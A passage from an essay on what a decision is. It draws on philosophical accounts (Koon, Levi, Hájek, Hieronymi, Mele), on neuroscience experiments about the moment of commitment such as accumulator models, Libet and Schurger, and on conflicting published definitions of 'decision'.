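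Koon also argues more generally that options can't depend only on people's states of mind. Anyone could have a duplicate in exactly the same state of mind who will be killed by a bus in the next instant. Even deciding takes some time, so the duplicate can't do anything and has no options. If options depended only on states of mind, nobody else would have any either. Someone who agrees with Mele that deciding is momentary may question the claim that it takes time. But Koon's point is that nothing a person does at a moment can change how the world is at that same moment, and it is hard to see how decisions could be an exception.

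Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and that there is then little reason to limit them to decisions, so he would also count bodily movements. He defines an option as a complete combination of the smallest movements a person can control over a short interval, including what she does with her mental faculties. He admits that this produces a dizzying number of options, since setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. But he suspects that any account would have this problem if someone spelled it out in enough detail.

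Koon's objection to making options depend only on the mind seems right. But options could still be decisions, because Hedden could accept that the outside world sometimes limits which decisions people can make. Hedden would then lose his main argument for treating options as decisions, but he would still have the church example. Koon could try to handle that example too, since his combinations include mental faculties as well as muscles.

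Koon's and Hedden's accounts agree about the task. On Koon's, one thing you can do now is type "yes" and press send, which is worth -11, the same as deciding to accept on Hedden's. Finishing the task takes weeks, so no movement you make today can accomplish it. The important restriction is therefore to what you can do *now*. *What Are Our Options?* similarly restricts options to actions that the agent can secure at the time. Mullen agrees with Hedden in typical cases but requires the agent to be certain that she can make the decision.

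### Betting on your own choice

The 0.3 in this example is a prediction about your own behaviour. Levi could allow it, as long as finishing isn't one of the options you are now choosing between. But his slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, by which he means that while you are deciding whether to accept, you shouldn't assign a probability to accepting.

He defends a weaker and a stronger version of this. The weaker thesis is that someone deliberating must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she can't already be certain which she will take. The stronger one is that she should not assign any probability at all to taking a particular option. On this view, Ruth can be certain she will take one flat or the other, but she shouldn't think there is a 70% chance she will take the larger one.

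Levi's argument relies on the common practice of measuring a person's probabilities by what she would pay for a bet. If Ruth would pay up to £70 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains, she presumably thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Suppose she prefers the larger flat, and someone offers her a ticket worth £100 if she takes that flat. At £90 she should buy the ticket, take the flat and make £10. The same reasoning works at any price up to £100, so by this measure she is certain that she will take the larger flat.

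But if she is certain of this, taking the small flat is not a serious possibility for her, and by Levi's weaker thesis it isn't one of her options. In every choice, anything worse than the best option would likewise not count as an option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks we should avoid this result by denying that people have such probabilities while they deliberate. He accepts that someone could have them without contradiction if she didn't use them to work out the value of bets, but he thinks they would then be useless to her.

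Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines this argument and a related one by Wolfgang Spohn. In a passage that Levi quotes, Rabinowicz objects that Ruth might be willing to buy the ticket and take the flat as a package, but not to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she would take the flat, she could be wary of paying £100 for a ticket that pays at most £100.

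Levi replies that this changes the example. He assumes that Ruth can simply choose to buy the ticket and take the flat, which leaves no room for doubt about whether she will take the flat. If she does have doubts, she is predicting what she will do and not deciding it.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues against using bets to measure probabilities. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning. The bet changes how likely he is to sleep, so his willingness to accept it doesn't measure how confident he was beforehand. A bet on your own choice interferes with the choice in the same way. The ticket gives Ruth a new reason to take the larger flat, so what she would pay for it is a poor measure of how likely she thought she was to take the flat before she was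 offered the ticket.

This seems a good answer to the betting argument. Levi says his argument was always conditional on measuring probabilities by bets, and Hájek gives a strong reason not to measure them that way here.

Hájek also questions whether people who have these probabilities must be certain of choosing the best option. Rational people can doubt their own rationality. Even someone who is certain that she will choose rationally may need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. Being certain that you won't do something also doesn't make you unable to do it. Hájek can be certain that he won't drink a shot of petrol with dinner, even though that option is available to him.

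Spohn also argues, without relying on bets, that probabilities for your own acts serve no purpose, because you should take the act you like best however likely you are to take it. Hájek replies that they can be useful for other things. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a probability for going to Iraq, you can't have one for her worrying either. But it is natural to wonder how likely she is to worry, even before you have decided where to go.

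This dispute also affects the choice between Savage and Jeffrey. Savage assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, while Jeffrey assigns them to all propositions, including those about what the agent will do. Levi therefore thinks his thesis makes Jeffrey's theory unacceptable. Theorists could avoid the problem by using only the probability of each outcome *given* an act, which is all the wine example needed. Hájek would also rather take such conditional probabilities as basic, though he doesn't think we should ban unconditional probabilities of acts.

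### Being certain and still having to decide

Even Levi's weaker thesis may be too strong. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes someone considering adopting a child. Her best friend is confident she will. She trusts her friend's judgement and so is confident too, but the decision is momentous and she hasn't made it yet. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, she doesn't have to forget or set aside her friend's prediction, and may just be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

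Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing what is certain from what doesn't depend on you. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness, and nothing you do can affect that chance, deciding whether to develop the illness is pointless, even though the outcome is uncertain. In the adoption case, the woman is certain of the outcome, but it still depends on her decision.

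Predicting what you will do is still different from deciding what to do. Ruth and her sister can both use evidence to predict whether Ruth will take the larger flat, but only Ruth can settle whether to take it, by considering what counts in favour of taking it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you fully believe them, that belief won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they must also make you decide to walk.

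Models of deliberation are the part of formal decision theory that comes closest to describing how people make up their minds. In Brian Skyrms's model, as Hájek describes it, an agent starts with a probability for each of her options and uses these to calculate expected utilities. She then raises the probabilities of the options that do better than her current position, and repeats. By the moment of decision, the probability of the option she chooses is close to 1. In Frank Arntzenius's version, deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing, which can happen while they are all still far from 1.

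Theorists who use these models describe the process that ends in a choice as a change in how likely the agent thinks she is to do something. But Hieronymi's walker was already sure what he would do before he had decided to do it. Ruth could likewise assign a probability of 1 to taking the larger flat when she decides to take it, or she could do so before deciding, because she trusts her sister.

*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the dispute about prediction is often terminological, and that James Joyce's rejection of Levi's slogan that "deliberation crowds out prediction" depends on how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief". If an intention to take the flat counts as a kind of belief that you will take it, then deciding to take it produces a prediction.

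### Acting without deciding first

When people deliberate, they rarely think about probabilities and utilities. Ruth, for example, thinks about kitchens and trains. The philosopher Philip Pettit contrasts this everyday, or "folk", deliberation with decision theory's account, and claims that acting without first making a decision is itself a decision.

If a decision is just the taking of an option, a man who unlocks his office door from habit makes a decision, because he could have stayed in the corridor. This holds whether or not he settled anything in his mind beforehand, whereas on the action view he decided nothing.

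Hieronymi makes a similar claim in a footnote, "To not make a decision is to decide", but about a narrower case. Her example is someone who faces a temptation, knows it is time to decide, and tries to let her own prediction of what she will do settle the matter. This person can't escape responsibility for what she then does intentionally by saying that she was only waiting to see what she would do. Hieronymi's claim is more plausible than the claim that the man at his office door made a decision, because the person facing the temptation knew she had a question to answer.

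Suppose Ruth had kept dithering until the agent let both flats to other people. A decision theorist could say that she had chosen to stay where she was, and could work out whether this was a mistake. Her friends would more naturally say that she never decided. They could both be right, because the theorist is talking about the option she took and her friends about whether she made up her mind.

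## Whether the brain shows a moment of decision

Ruth's friends want to know whether she made up her mind, but even a very good recording of her brain may not settle the question.

What the recording should look like depends on what deciding is. If deciding is an action, Ruth should go fairly suddenly from being unsettled to being settled, and she should have some control over the change, for example by being able to put it off. If the passive view is right, the change should still be fairly sudden, but it should come when the considerations for one flat have built up far enough, whether or not she does anything to bring it on. If the construct view is right, researchers should often find only a gradual change that people later describe as a decision. Decision theorists needn't expect anything in particular, because for them Ruth's decision is the option she took.

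Most of the research is about whether there is a sudden event. Such an event would count against the construct view, but it wouldn't help us choose between the other two views, since both predict it.

### Moving dots and running totals

The standard experiment uses the cloud of moving dots that Carruthers discusses. Some of the dots move together, while the rest jump at random. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the proportion that move together.

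Psychologists explain people's answers with accumulator models. In the simplest version, each glimpse of the dots provides a little noisy evidence, which the brain adds to a running total. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The person answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound, *a*, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −*a*. Carruthers infers from this crossing of a bound that decisions are passive.

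Suppose the dots are in fact moving right. Let *v*, the drift, be the average speed at which the total rises, and let *s* be the amount of noise. Then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If we set *v* and *s* to 1 and measure time in seconds, we get:

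| Bound (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

The times follow from the accuracies. With a bound of 1, the total finishes at +1 on 88% of trials and at −1 on the other 12%, so on average it finishes at 0.76. Since it drifts upwards by 1 unit per second, it takes 0.76 seconds on average to finish.

A higher bound makes people slower and more accurate, but each extra second improves accuracy less. Raising the bound from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.6 seconds and removes more than half of the errors. Raising it again to 2 adds almost as much time but improves accuracy by only three percentage points.

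The model also covers cases in which nothing favours either answer. If the dots have no overall direction, the drift is zero and accuracy is 0.5, but noise alone still moves the total to a bound, after an average of a²/s² seconds. The same description could apply to the shopper with two identical cans.

Real answers take longer than these formulas imply, because the brain takes time to process what the eyes receive and to start the hand moving. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) say in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* that these delays typically add more than 300 milliseconds, even to fairly fast decisions.

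### Looking for the moment of commitment

The model is popular partly because neuroscientists have found brain cells whose activity resembles the running total. According to *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022), many studies locate the competition between options in the regions that control the resulting movement. These are areas involved in moving the eyes when the subject answers by looking left or right, and areas involved in moving the arm when it answers by reaching.

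But researchers have argued for years about what individual cells do. The activity of some seems to ramp up steadily before a choice, while that of others seems to jump. These patterns are hard to tell apart in averages. If a cell's activity jumps at 0.3 seconds on one trial, 0.5 on the next and 0.8 on the one after, its average over many trials will rise smoothly, even though it didn't rise smoothly on any of them. So to find a moment of commitment, researchers have to look at single trials.

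Carlos Brody's laboratory at Princeton found a way to do this in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The team trained rats to listen to clicks from a loudspeaker on each side. Each rat kept its nose in a central port while the clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second, then got water if it turned to the side with more clicks. Meanwhile, the team recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region connected to it.

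Luo and colleagues first used a deep-learning method to describe how the brain activity changed over time, without assumptions from accumulator models. They found two phases. At first the clicks pushed the activity one way or the other. Later the activity changed mostly by itself, in a different direction, and further clicks hardly affected it. They proposed that the rat made up its mind when the first phase ended and the second began.

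To find when this switch happened on each trial, they used a simpler model, an ordinary accumulator in which each neuron represents the running total differently once the total reaches a bound. They could detect the switch on 34.7% of trials. Its timing varied a lot and wasn't tied to when the clicks started or stopped, or to when the rat moved. Sometimes the switch came a second or more before the movement.

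If the rat had made up its mind at the switch, later clicks shouldn't have affected which way it turned. Luo and colleagues checked this on the 9,397 trials where the switch came at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. Clicks affected the rat's choice until the switch, when their influence fell abruptly to zero. When the team lined up the same sort of data by the start of the clicks instead of by the switch, the influence changed smoothly over time, so the usual way of averaging would have hidden the drop.

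This is good evidence that some choices involve a moment of commitment, and it fits what philosophers mean by being settled. A rat often starts preparing a movement before the first click, because its recent trials bias it towards one side. But a rat that is leaning left still responds to clicks on the right until the switch, when it stops responding to them. Like the rat's early bias, Ruth's desire for the small flat left her question open.

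On about two thirds of trials, however, the team found no switch. On some of these, the clicks may have ended before the total reached a bound. Consistent with this, the team detected the switch more often when the evidence was strong, and the rats made more mistakes when no switch was detected. But the team detected it less often than their model predicted, and the rats still turned left or right on all the trials without a detected switch. Perhaps animals sometimes commit before they move, and at other times just move when they have to, towards whichever side the evidence favours at that point.

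### Changing one's mind on the way

If the decision is final once the bound is reached, evidence that the brain processes afterwards should have no effect on it. Van den Berg and colleagues found that such evidence sometimes does have an effect.

Their results come from four people, who each completed thousands of trials with the moving dots. They answered by moving a handle to one of four targets, each of which combined a direction (left or right) with a confidence level (high or low). The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, but people still switched targets mid-movement on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the person. Most of these switches changed only their stated confidence. People reversed their answer about the direction of the dots on roughly 0.7% to 4% of trials.

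The dots had gone by then, but the brain was still processing them. When people started to move, the last 400 milliseconds or so of dots they had seen had not yet influenced their answer. When they reversed their answer, these last dots had tended to move in the direction opposite to their first choice. Van den Berg and colleagues could explain the reversals by letting the running total keep changing for a while after it reached the bound. They conclude that reaching the bound ends deliberation only for the purpose of starting a response.

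People may also change their minds without such leftover evidence. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that most reversals in its experiment followed unusually slow first responses, which suggests a different mechanism. Confidence also affects how often people change their minds. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020) describes an experiment that raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, and those whose confidence rose most showed the largest drop in changes of mind. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) suggests that some apparent cases of choice blindness may be real changes of mind by people who were unsure to begin with.

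None of this shows that there was no decision to begin with. If Ruth had chosen the small flat on Friday, her friends would have said that she had changed her mind, which implies that she had already made a decision. Van den Berg's participants also needed more than a slight tip in the total towards the other side to reverse their answer. Intentions resist change in a similar way, since people who have settled on something don't usually reconsider it every time they think of a small point against it.

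The reversals are more of a problem for the claim that the decision *is* the crossing of the bound. If someone can cross the bound and still be weighing the evidence, the crossing may only be enough to start her hand moving. The reversals are also hard to reconcile with the finding that rats ignored clicks that came after the switch. People may accept a lower standard for starting to move when they know they can correct themselves on the way, whereas a rat with its nose in a port gains nothing by starting early.

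### Whether choosing and moving are one process

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain first chooses and then moves. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* reports recordings from cells in two areas of the motor cortex. The cells could not be sorted into those for deciding and those for preparing or carrying out a movement. The paper describes them as parts of a single system in which options compete until one wins.

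Choosing and moving could be one process and still include a distinct moment of choosing, so this result supports the construct view less than it may seem to. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* also reports a change at the moment of commitment. During deliberation, the cells' activity varied within a narrow range of patterns as the evidence changed and the need to answer became more urgent. At commitment, the same cells switched to a very different set of patterns. The paper is therefore evidence against a separate part of the brain for deciding, but not against a moment of decision.

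### Libet's wrist movements

In the experiments described so far, people and rats responded to external evidence. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet studied movements that people made whenever they felt like it. His results became famous because they seemed to cast doubt on free will.

Libet asked people to watch a fast-moving clock and flex their wrist at a moment of their choosing. Afterwards they reported what the clock had shown when they first became aware of the urge, or the decision, to flex. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity known as the readiness potential. On average it began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, whereas people dated their awareness to about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain had decided unconsciously, about a third of a second before the person knew.

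If he was right, there is a moment of decision, but people are wrong about when it happens. It would also be hard to see how they could control it.

Mele, in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), objects that an urge is not a decision. The start of the build-up could be an urge to flex soon, something that helps to cause such an urge, or the person imagining the movement. The decision might then come much later, when she becomes aware of the urge or even after that. When Mele took part in an experiment of this kind, he never noticed any urge to flex, so he silently said "now!" to himself each time and reported when he had said it.

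He supports his objection with an experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller, who asked people to wait for a tone and only then decide whether to tap a key. Brain activity before the tone was the same whether or not people went on to tap, so it probably was not a decision to tap. When they did tap, their muscles became active about 150 milliseconds after the tone. If they decided after hearing it, then a decision can produce a movement in less than 150 milliseconds, and there is no reason to think that Libet's participants decided 550 milliseconds before they moved.

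Libet would also have missed any build-up that didn't lead to a movement, because his equipment kept a recording only when a muscle moved. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues later had a computer predict people's movements from their brain activity and turn on a red light as a signal to stop. Mele reports that people could still cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it started, even though the build-up had begun much earlier, so the start of the build-up doesn't commit anyone to moving.

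### Schurger's reinterpretation

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued in 2012 that most of the readiness potential isn't a sign of a decision. They used an accumulator model, but Libet's participants had no evidence to accumulate. In this version, the total consists mainly of random fluctuations in brain activity, plus a weak push from the participants' knowledge that they are supposed to move at some point. A participant moves when the total crosses a threshold.

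The slow build-up then results from how researchers calculate it. They take the brain activity recorded in the seconds before each movement and average it across movements. If you did the same with temperatures before the hottest days of the last fifty summers, the average would climb for several days, because one day's temperature is usually close to the next day's and you picked days on which it ended up high. Similarly, a build-up in the average before a movement doesn't show that the brain had already decided to move when the build-up began.

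Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a click that signaled them to press a button at once. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when their fluctuating brain activity is already near the threshold, and the recordings matched this prediction. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018), the model places the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of it. If so, Libet's gap between deciding and being aware of it mostly disappears.

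Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time*, later replaced the pure noise of the original model with noise that is correlated over time, as real brain activity is. But Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, regard the evidence for random fluctuations as only indirect so far, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the significance of the readiness potential as contested.

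Even if Schurger is right about the wrist movements, the important decision may have come earlier. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to flex their wrists before any build-up began, and had only the exact timing left to decide. Nobody recorded that earlier decision, which they presumably made when they agreed to take part.

The timing was a case of picking. One moment was as good as another, so it isn't surprising if noise determined which moment participants picked. The model is some evidence for the passive view of picking, because the person does nothing to make the noise cross the threshold. But it doesn't show that noise also determines choices between options people care about.

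### Choices that matter

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of choice directly. Participants rated 50 charities and campaign groups by how much they would like each to receive $1,000. They then saw pairs of these causes and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, the key determined which organisation might get the $1,000, while in others both might get $500 whichever key the person pressed. The donations were real, although a lottery determined which choices the researchers would honour. Some pairs were easy, because the person had rated one cause much higher than the other, and some were hard.

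| Kind of choice | Mean time to respond (seconds) | Choices that matched earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential, easy | 2.13 | 99% |
| Consequential, hard | 2.52 | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 | 49% |

People took longer over consequential choices and followed their preferences, but they made arbitrary choices quickly and more or less at random.

The 18 people whose data the team analysed showed a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much weaker before consequential ones. Individually, 14 of the 18 showed a significant build-up before arbitrary choices and 5 did before consequential ones. One statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether the build-up before consequential choices was completely absent, and the team allows that it may only have been greatly reduced. A later signal, which reflects preparation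 to move one hand and not the other, was the same for both kinds of choice, as expected, since people were pressing the same keys.

People took more than twice as long over the consequential choices, which might have explained the missing build-up. Maoz and colleagues therefore compared the faster half of the participants on consequential choices with the slower half on arbitrary ones, and the difference remained. They also considered whether people making consequential choices were simply reacting to the name of a favourite cause, as a driver reacts to a red light. If so, hard pairs shouldn't have taken longer than easy ones, but they did.

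This is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about important decisions from Libet's work. But it doesn't show that important decisions have no moment. In the model that Maoz and colleagues propose, an important decision also ends when a total reaches a threshold, but in a different part of the brain, which they call "Region X". The total there reflects how much the person values each option. Their electrode sat over the region that they think handles arbitrary choices, so it wouldn't have detected the total in Region X reaching its threshold. They assumed that this happens and did not observe it. They also say that other models would fit their data equally well.

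### From two buttons to two flats

Choosing a charity resembles choosing a flat more than flexing a wrist does, because it involves real preferences and has no correct answer for the experimenter to check. But the choice takes about two seconds, and people had already rated every cause. Ruth took three weeks, and Luo and colleagues limit their conclusions to decisions that take between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds.

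Dots and clicks arrive at a rate that the experimenter sets, but Ruth's considerations come mostly from memory and imagination. Van den Berg and colleagues think that decisions like hers also draw on samples that arrive over time, though they admit that researchers know less about them. Ruth can also influence which samples she gets, and so the drift, which in the dots experiment depends mainly on the screen. If she spends an evening picturing the larger kitchen, her total will rise partly because she chose to think about it. This gives her some control over where the total ends up, even if the crossing itself is passive.

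A running total also has to measure the same thing throughout. Ruth cared mostly about rent in the first week and mostly about sleep in the third, so a total from the first week would no longer have reflected what mattered most to her. She also stopped deliberating to sleep, work and think about other things. It seems more likely that she remembered her main reasons and weighed them again each time she came back to the question.

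If so, there may have been many crossings. Suppose that on Monday evening she also weighed the options, came to favour the larger flat and stopped thinking about it, but started again on Tuesday. What then made Thursday's crossing her decision and Monday's only a passing preference? A supporter of the construct view could say they differ only because she never reopened the question after Thursday. In that case, nothing in her brain on Thursday evening made it the moment of decision, and people could identify it as such only later. A supporter of the action view would answer that on Monday she only concluded that the larger flat was better, while on Thursday she also formed an intention to take it. The experiments with dots and clicks can't help choose between these views, because the only question they leave open is a cognitive one.

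Ruth chooses between these two flats only once, which is also a practical obstacle to finding a moment of decision in her brain. Researchers calculate a readiness potential by averaging over many movements, and even the single-trial method that Luo and colleagues used depends on a model they fitted to many trials by the same animal.

### What would favour each view

The best support for the action view would be evidence that people can settle a question or leave it open at will, given the same information. An experimenter could play people clicks like those the rats heard, asking them on some trials to make up their minds as soon as they can and on others to keep an open mind until a light comes on. If the action view is right, later clicks should stop affecting people's answers soon after they set out to settle the question, even when neither side is clearly ahead.

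A defender of the passive view could say that the instruction to keep an open mind just raised the bound. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to show that people can commit themselves promptly when the total is far below the usual bound. Schurger's interrupted participants give reason for caution, because although they all pressed the button in response to the click, their speed seemed to depend on the level of a random fluctuation at the time.

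Luo and colleagues also suggest that signals from the midbrain might trigger the switch they observed. If the switch needs such a trigger, then commitment is more than the evidence reaching a certain level, which would be a problem for a simple version of the passive view. Even then, it wouldn't mean that the rat controls the trigger.

The evidence would most strongly support the passive view if the running total and the height of the bound predicted the moment of commitment as well as anything could, and knowing what the person was trying to do at that moment did not improve the prediction. The view would gain further support if people who were trying to keep an open mind had often stopped responding to new evidence anyway.

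The strongest support for the construct view would come from studying choices that take hours or days and finding no sudden change, using methods sensitive enough to detect one. New considerations would affect people less and less, with no abrupt drop, yet people would still name a moment when they had decided. The support would be stronger still if researchers could shift that reported moment by changing what happened afterwards. Earlier experiments on simple movements already suggest that such reports depend on events after the movement, and that people may infer when they decided from when they moved. This is partly why Maoz and colleagues chose not to ask people when they had decided.

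Some of this could be tested without recording anyone's brain. The rats' choices showed when they were committed, because later clicks stopped affecting them. Researchers could follow many people choosing between two flats and give each of them the same news at a different point in their search, such as that the rent on one flat has come down by £50 a month. If the news sways people until roughly the day they say they decided, and then abruptly stops, they were probably right about the day.

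## Why people can use the concept but not define it

Suppose researchers followed people choosing between two flats and found the day on which news about the rent stopped affecting their choice. The researchers would still need a reason to call that the day of the decision. They could look for one in a definition of "decision", but the published definitions conflict on ordinary cases.

### The published definitions

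Powell searched for definitions and found very few. Aristotle, as Powell summarises him, thought of a decision as a deliberate choice of action, reached by reasoning and aimed at a good end. Powell objects that this is about how to decide well, and doesn't help people find the decisions they have to make. Mathematicians usually just represent the decision with a letter, such as *x*, although they can't use the letter until somebody has said in words what kind of decision it is. Powell was especially surprised that Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel prize-winning psychologist who studied how people decide, seems never to have defined the word.

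Eilon had made the same complaint in 1969, calling it a "somewhat perplexing fact" that most books on management and decision theory contained no specific definition of a decision. But he spent only a page on the question, and drew mainly on Harald Ofstad. In 1961 Ofstad had written that to make a decision is to judge what one ought to do in a situation, after deliberating on some alternative courses of action. Eilon thought the essential points were that the decision-maker has several alternatives, compares them and evaluates their outcomes.

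Decision analysts are the only group Powell found who regularly define "decision". He traces their definitions to Ronald Howard's 1966 definition, an "irrevocable allocation of resources". By 2015 Howard had added that a decision must be a choice between two or more alternatives. Powell thinks Howard included "irrevocable" to exclude only thinking about a choice.

Powell defines a decision as "information we control". For example, a baker ordering flour knows how much is in the storeroom, and tomorrow she will learn how much bread her customers want. The size of her order is also new information, but she controls it, so it is her decision. Powell's aim is practical, since people can't make a better decision until they recognise that they are making one.

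### Trying the definitions on cases

Mele defines deciding as a momentary mental action of forming an intention. We can apply his definition and the earlier ones to Ruth's case, to the harder cases, and to one more. Ruth plans to drive to her sister's on Sunday and settles on the coast road instead of the motorway. On Saturday her sister falls ill, so Ruth never makes the trip.

| Was this a decision? | Ofstad | Howard 1966 | Howard 2015 | Powell | Mele |
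|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth settles on the larger flat on Thursday | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A driver changes lanes while chatting | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A fire commander gives an order at once | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A shopper takes one of two identical cans | No | Only at the till | Only at the till | Yes | Only if she dithers |
| A woman stays for a drink against her best judgement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
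| A committee drifts into a hiring freeze | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A program selects a currency converter | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it has intentions |
| Ruth plans a route and never drives it | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

(The answers under Howard's name assume that a little fuel, time or computing power counts as a resource.)

Ofstad's definition is wrong about the woman in the bar. She judged that she ought to go home, so by his definition she decided to go home, but she decided to stay. He has defined a person's best judgement. His definition also excludes the shopper, who has no view about which can she ought to take.

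Howard's definitions exclude what Ruth did on Thursday evening, because she could still have backed out on Friday. But people often reverse their decisions, which they couldn't do if decisions had to be irrevocable. A decision analyst might not mind this exclusion, since a client who has only talked about building a factory hasn't spent anything yet. Powell objects that the definition excludes planning altogether. It wouldn't cover the path Google Maps chooses, which may change with the traffic, or a decision about how to decide, such as how heavily to count tolls when looking for the shortest route.

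The 1966 definition may also be too broad. A cook who knocks over a bottle of wine has irrevocably parted with it, and only the word "allocation" suggests that this wasn't a decision. Howard's later version excludes the spilled wine by requiring a choice between alternatives, but it doesn't specify whether the person has to consider the alternatives or they only have to exist. The fire commander, for example, could have sent the hose round the back but never thought of it. Powell notes that another textbook definition, by David Skinner, mentions neither alternatives nor irrevocability, so under it a driver who just follows the route on the screen would also be making a decision.

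Powell's definition admits every case in the table, which is a reason to suspect it is too broad. Suppose that on Tuesday Ruth tells a friend, "I'm leaning towards the small one, but I haven't decided." She controls the information she gives her friend, and it changes what the friend knows. Powell could call this a decision about what to say, since he lists messages among his types of decision, but then every remark anyone makes is a decision. If the friend asks on Wednesday whether Ruth has decided yet, her decisions about what to say would not answer the question.

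Mele's definition seems to match ordinary speech best on Ruth, the route and the woman in the bar. It does less well with the fire commander. Many people would say that he decided to send his crew in, even if he never had an open question to settle. The experiments on side effects also suggest that people will sometimes say someone decided to do a thing without intending it.

One might try to fix these definitions by adding conditions. *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered ai* proposes that a decision task needs an uncertain state of the world, a set of possible responses, and a rule for scoring each response once the state is known. For example, an official predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend doesn't know what the prisoner will do, and researchers can score the prediction later. A reader objected that people also make decisions when they know exactly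 what each option will bring, and the researcher, who signs herself Jessica, conceded the point. Another reader quoted a five-part definition from a healthcare management textbook by Alemi and Gustafson, but it also requires uncertainty, so both definitions exclude a choice between two familiar flavours of ice cream.

Bergstra drops deliberation as a requirement, but insists that every decision ends a phase of indecision, however short. This seems to exclude the driver and include Ruth, but he also says we may have to postulate the phase, since there may be no record of it. This is surprising, because he doesn't let us postulate a decision from the fact that people evacuated a building. If we can always suppose a moment of indecision that left no trace, the requirement won't exclude much, since we could suppose that even the driver hesitated for a tenth of a second.

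### One word for three things

Deciding is hard to define partly because some writers define the process, others the event and others the result. Powell lists five uses of the word, including the outcome of a sports contest or an election, which may not be something any one person decided.

Some specialists may use related words to mean something else. The philosopher Don Ross has conjectured that when economists talk about choice, they mean a pattern in how whole populations respond to incentives. If petrol becomes more expensive and a million people drive slightly less, economists can call this choice without assuming that each driver thought it over. Nagatsu and Põder (2019), in *What is the economic concept of choice?*, tested two predictions of this conjecture in a survey experiment and confirmed them, with some qualifications.

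But ambiguity doesn't usually make a word hard to define, since a dictionary can list the meanings. And people seem to disagree even when they know which meaning is in question, so ambiguity can't be the whole problem. If we ask specifically about the event, people will still disagree about whether there was a moment at which the driver decided to change lanes.

### Conditions that usually go together

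When Ruth settles on the larger flat, she has more than one option, she has thought about them, she commits herself, and she knows that she is doing so. These four conditions occur together so often that people rarely have to ask which of them makes something a decision. In the harder cases, only some of them are met. The shopper knows what she is doing but has nothing to think about. The driver could stay behind the lorry, but he doesn't think about that option and barely notices what he does.

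Something similar happened with death. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at more or less the same time. Once doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had stopped working, they had to decide which of these mattered, and people who had used the word "dead" all their lives disagreed.

People could agree on every fact about a set of events and still disagree about how many of them were decisions. With sixteen events, one for each possible combination of the four conditions, someone who requires all four conditions will count one decision, and someone who requires at least three will count five. Someone who requires only commitment will count eight, and someone who accepts any one condition as enough will count fifteen.

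Some direct evidence that people's definitions leave out what guides their use of a concept comes from a study of "choice", which isn't quite the same as "decision". In *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s) of choice?*, Shepard and O'Grady (2016) asked 60 English speakers in the United States to define "making a choice". Of their definitions, 92% mentioned alternatives, 58% mentioned evaluation, and 30% mentioned deciding or committing oneself. While 97% included at least one of these, only 15% included all three. No other theme appeared in more than 10%.

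Another 60 people then read short stories. In one, Stephanie tells a friend that she will go on a camping trip. In another version, she says the same thing, but neither she nor her friend knows that the organisers have already cancelled the trip. People rated, from 0 to 7, whether she made a choice to go. When characters agreed to do something, the ratings were the same whether or not it was really available. When characters declined, the ratings differed only slightly. The average in every version was within a point of the top of the scale.

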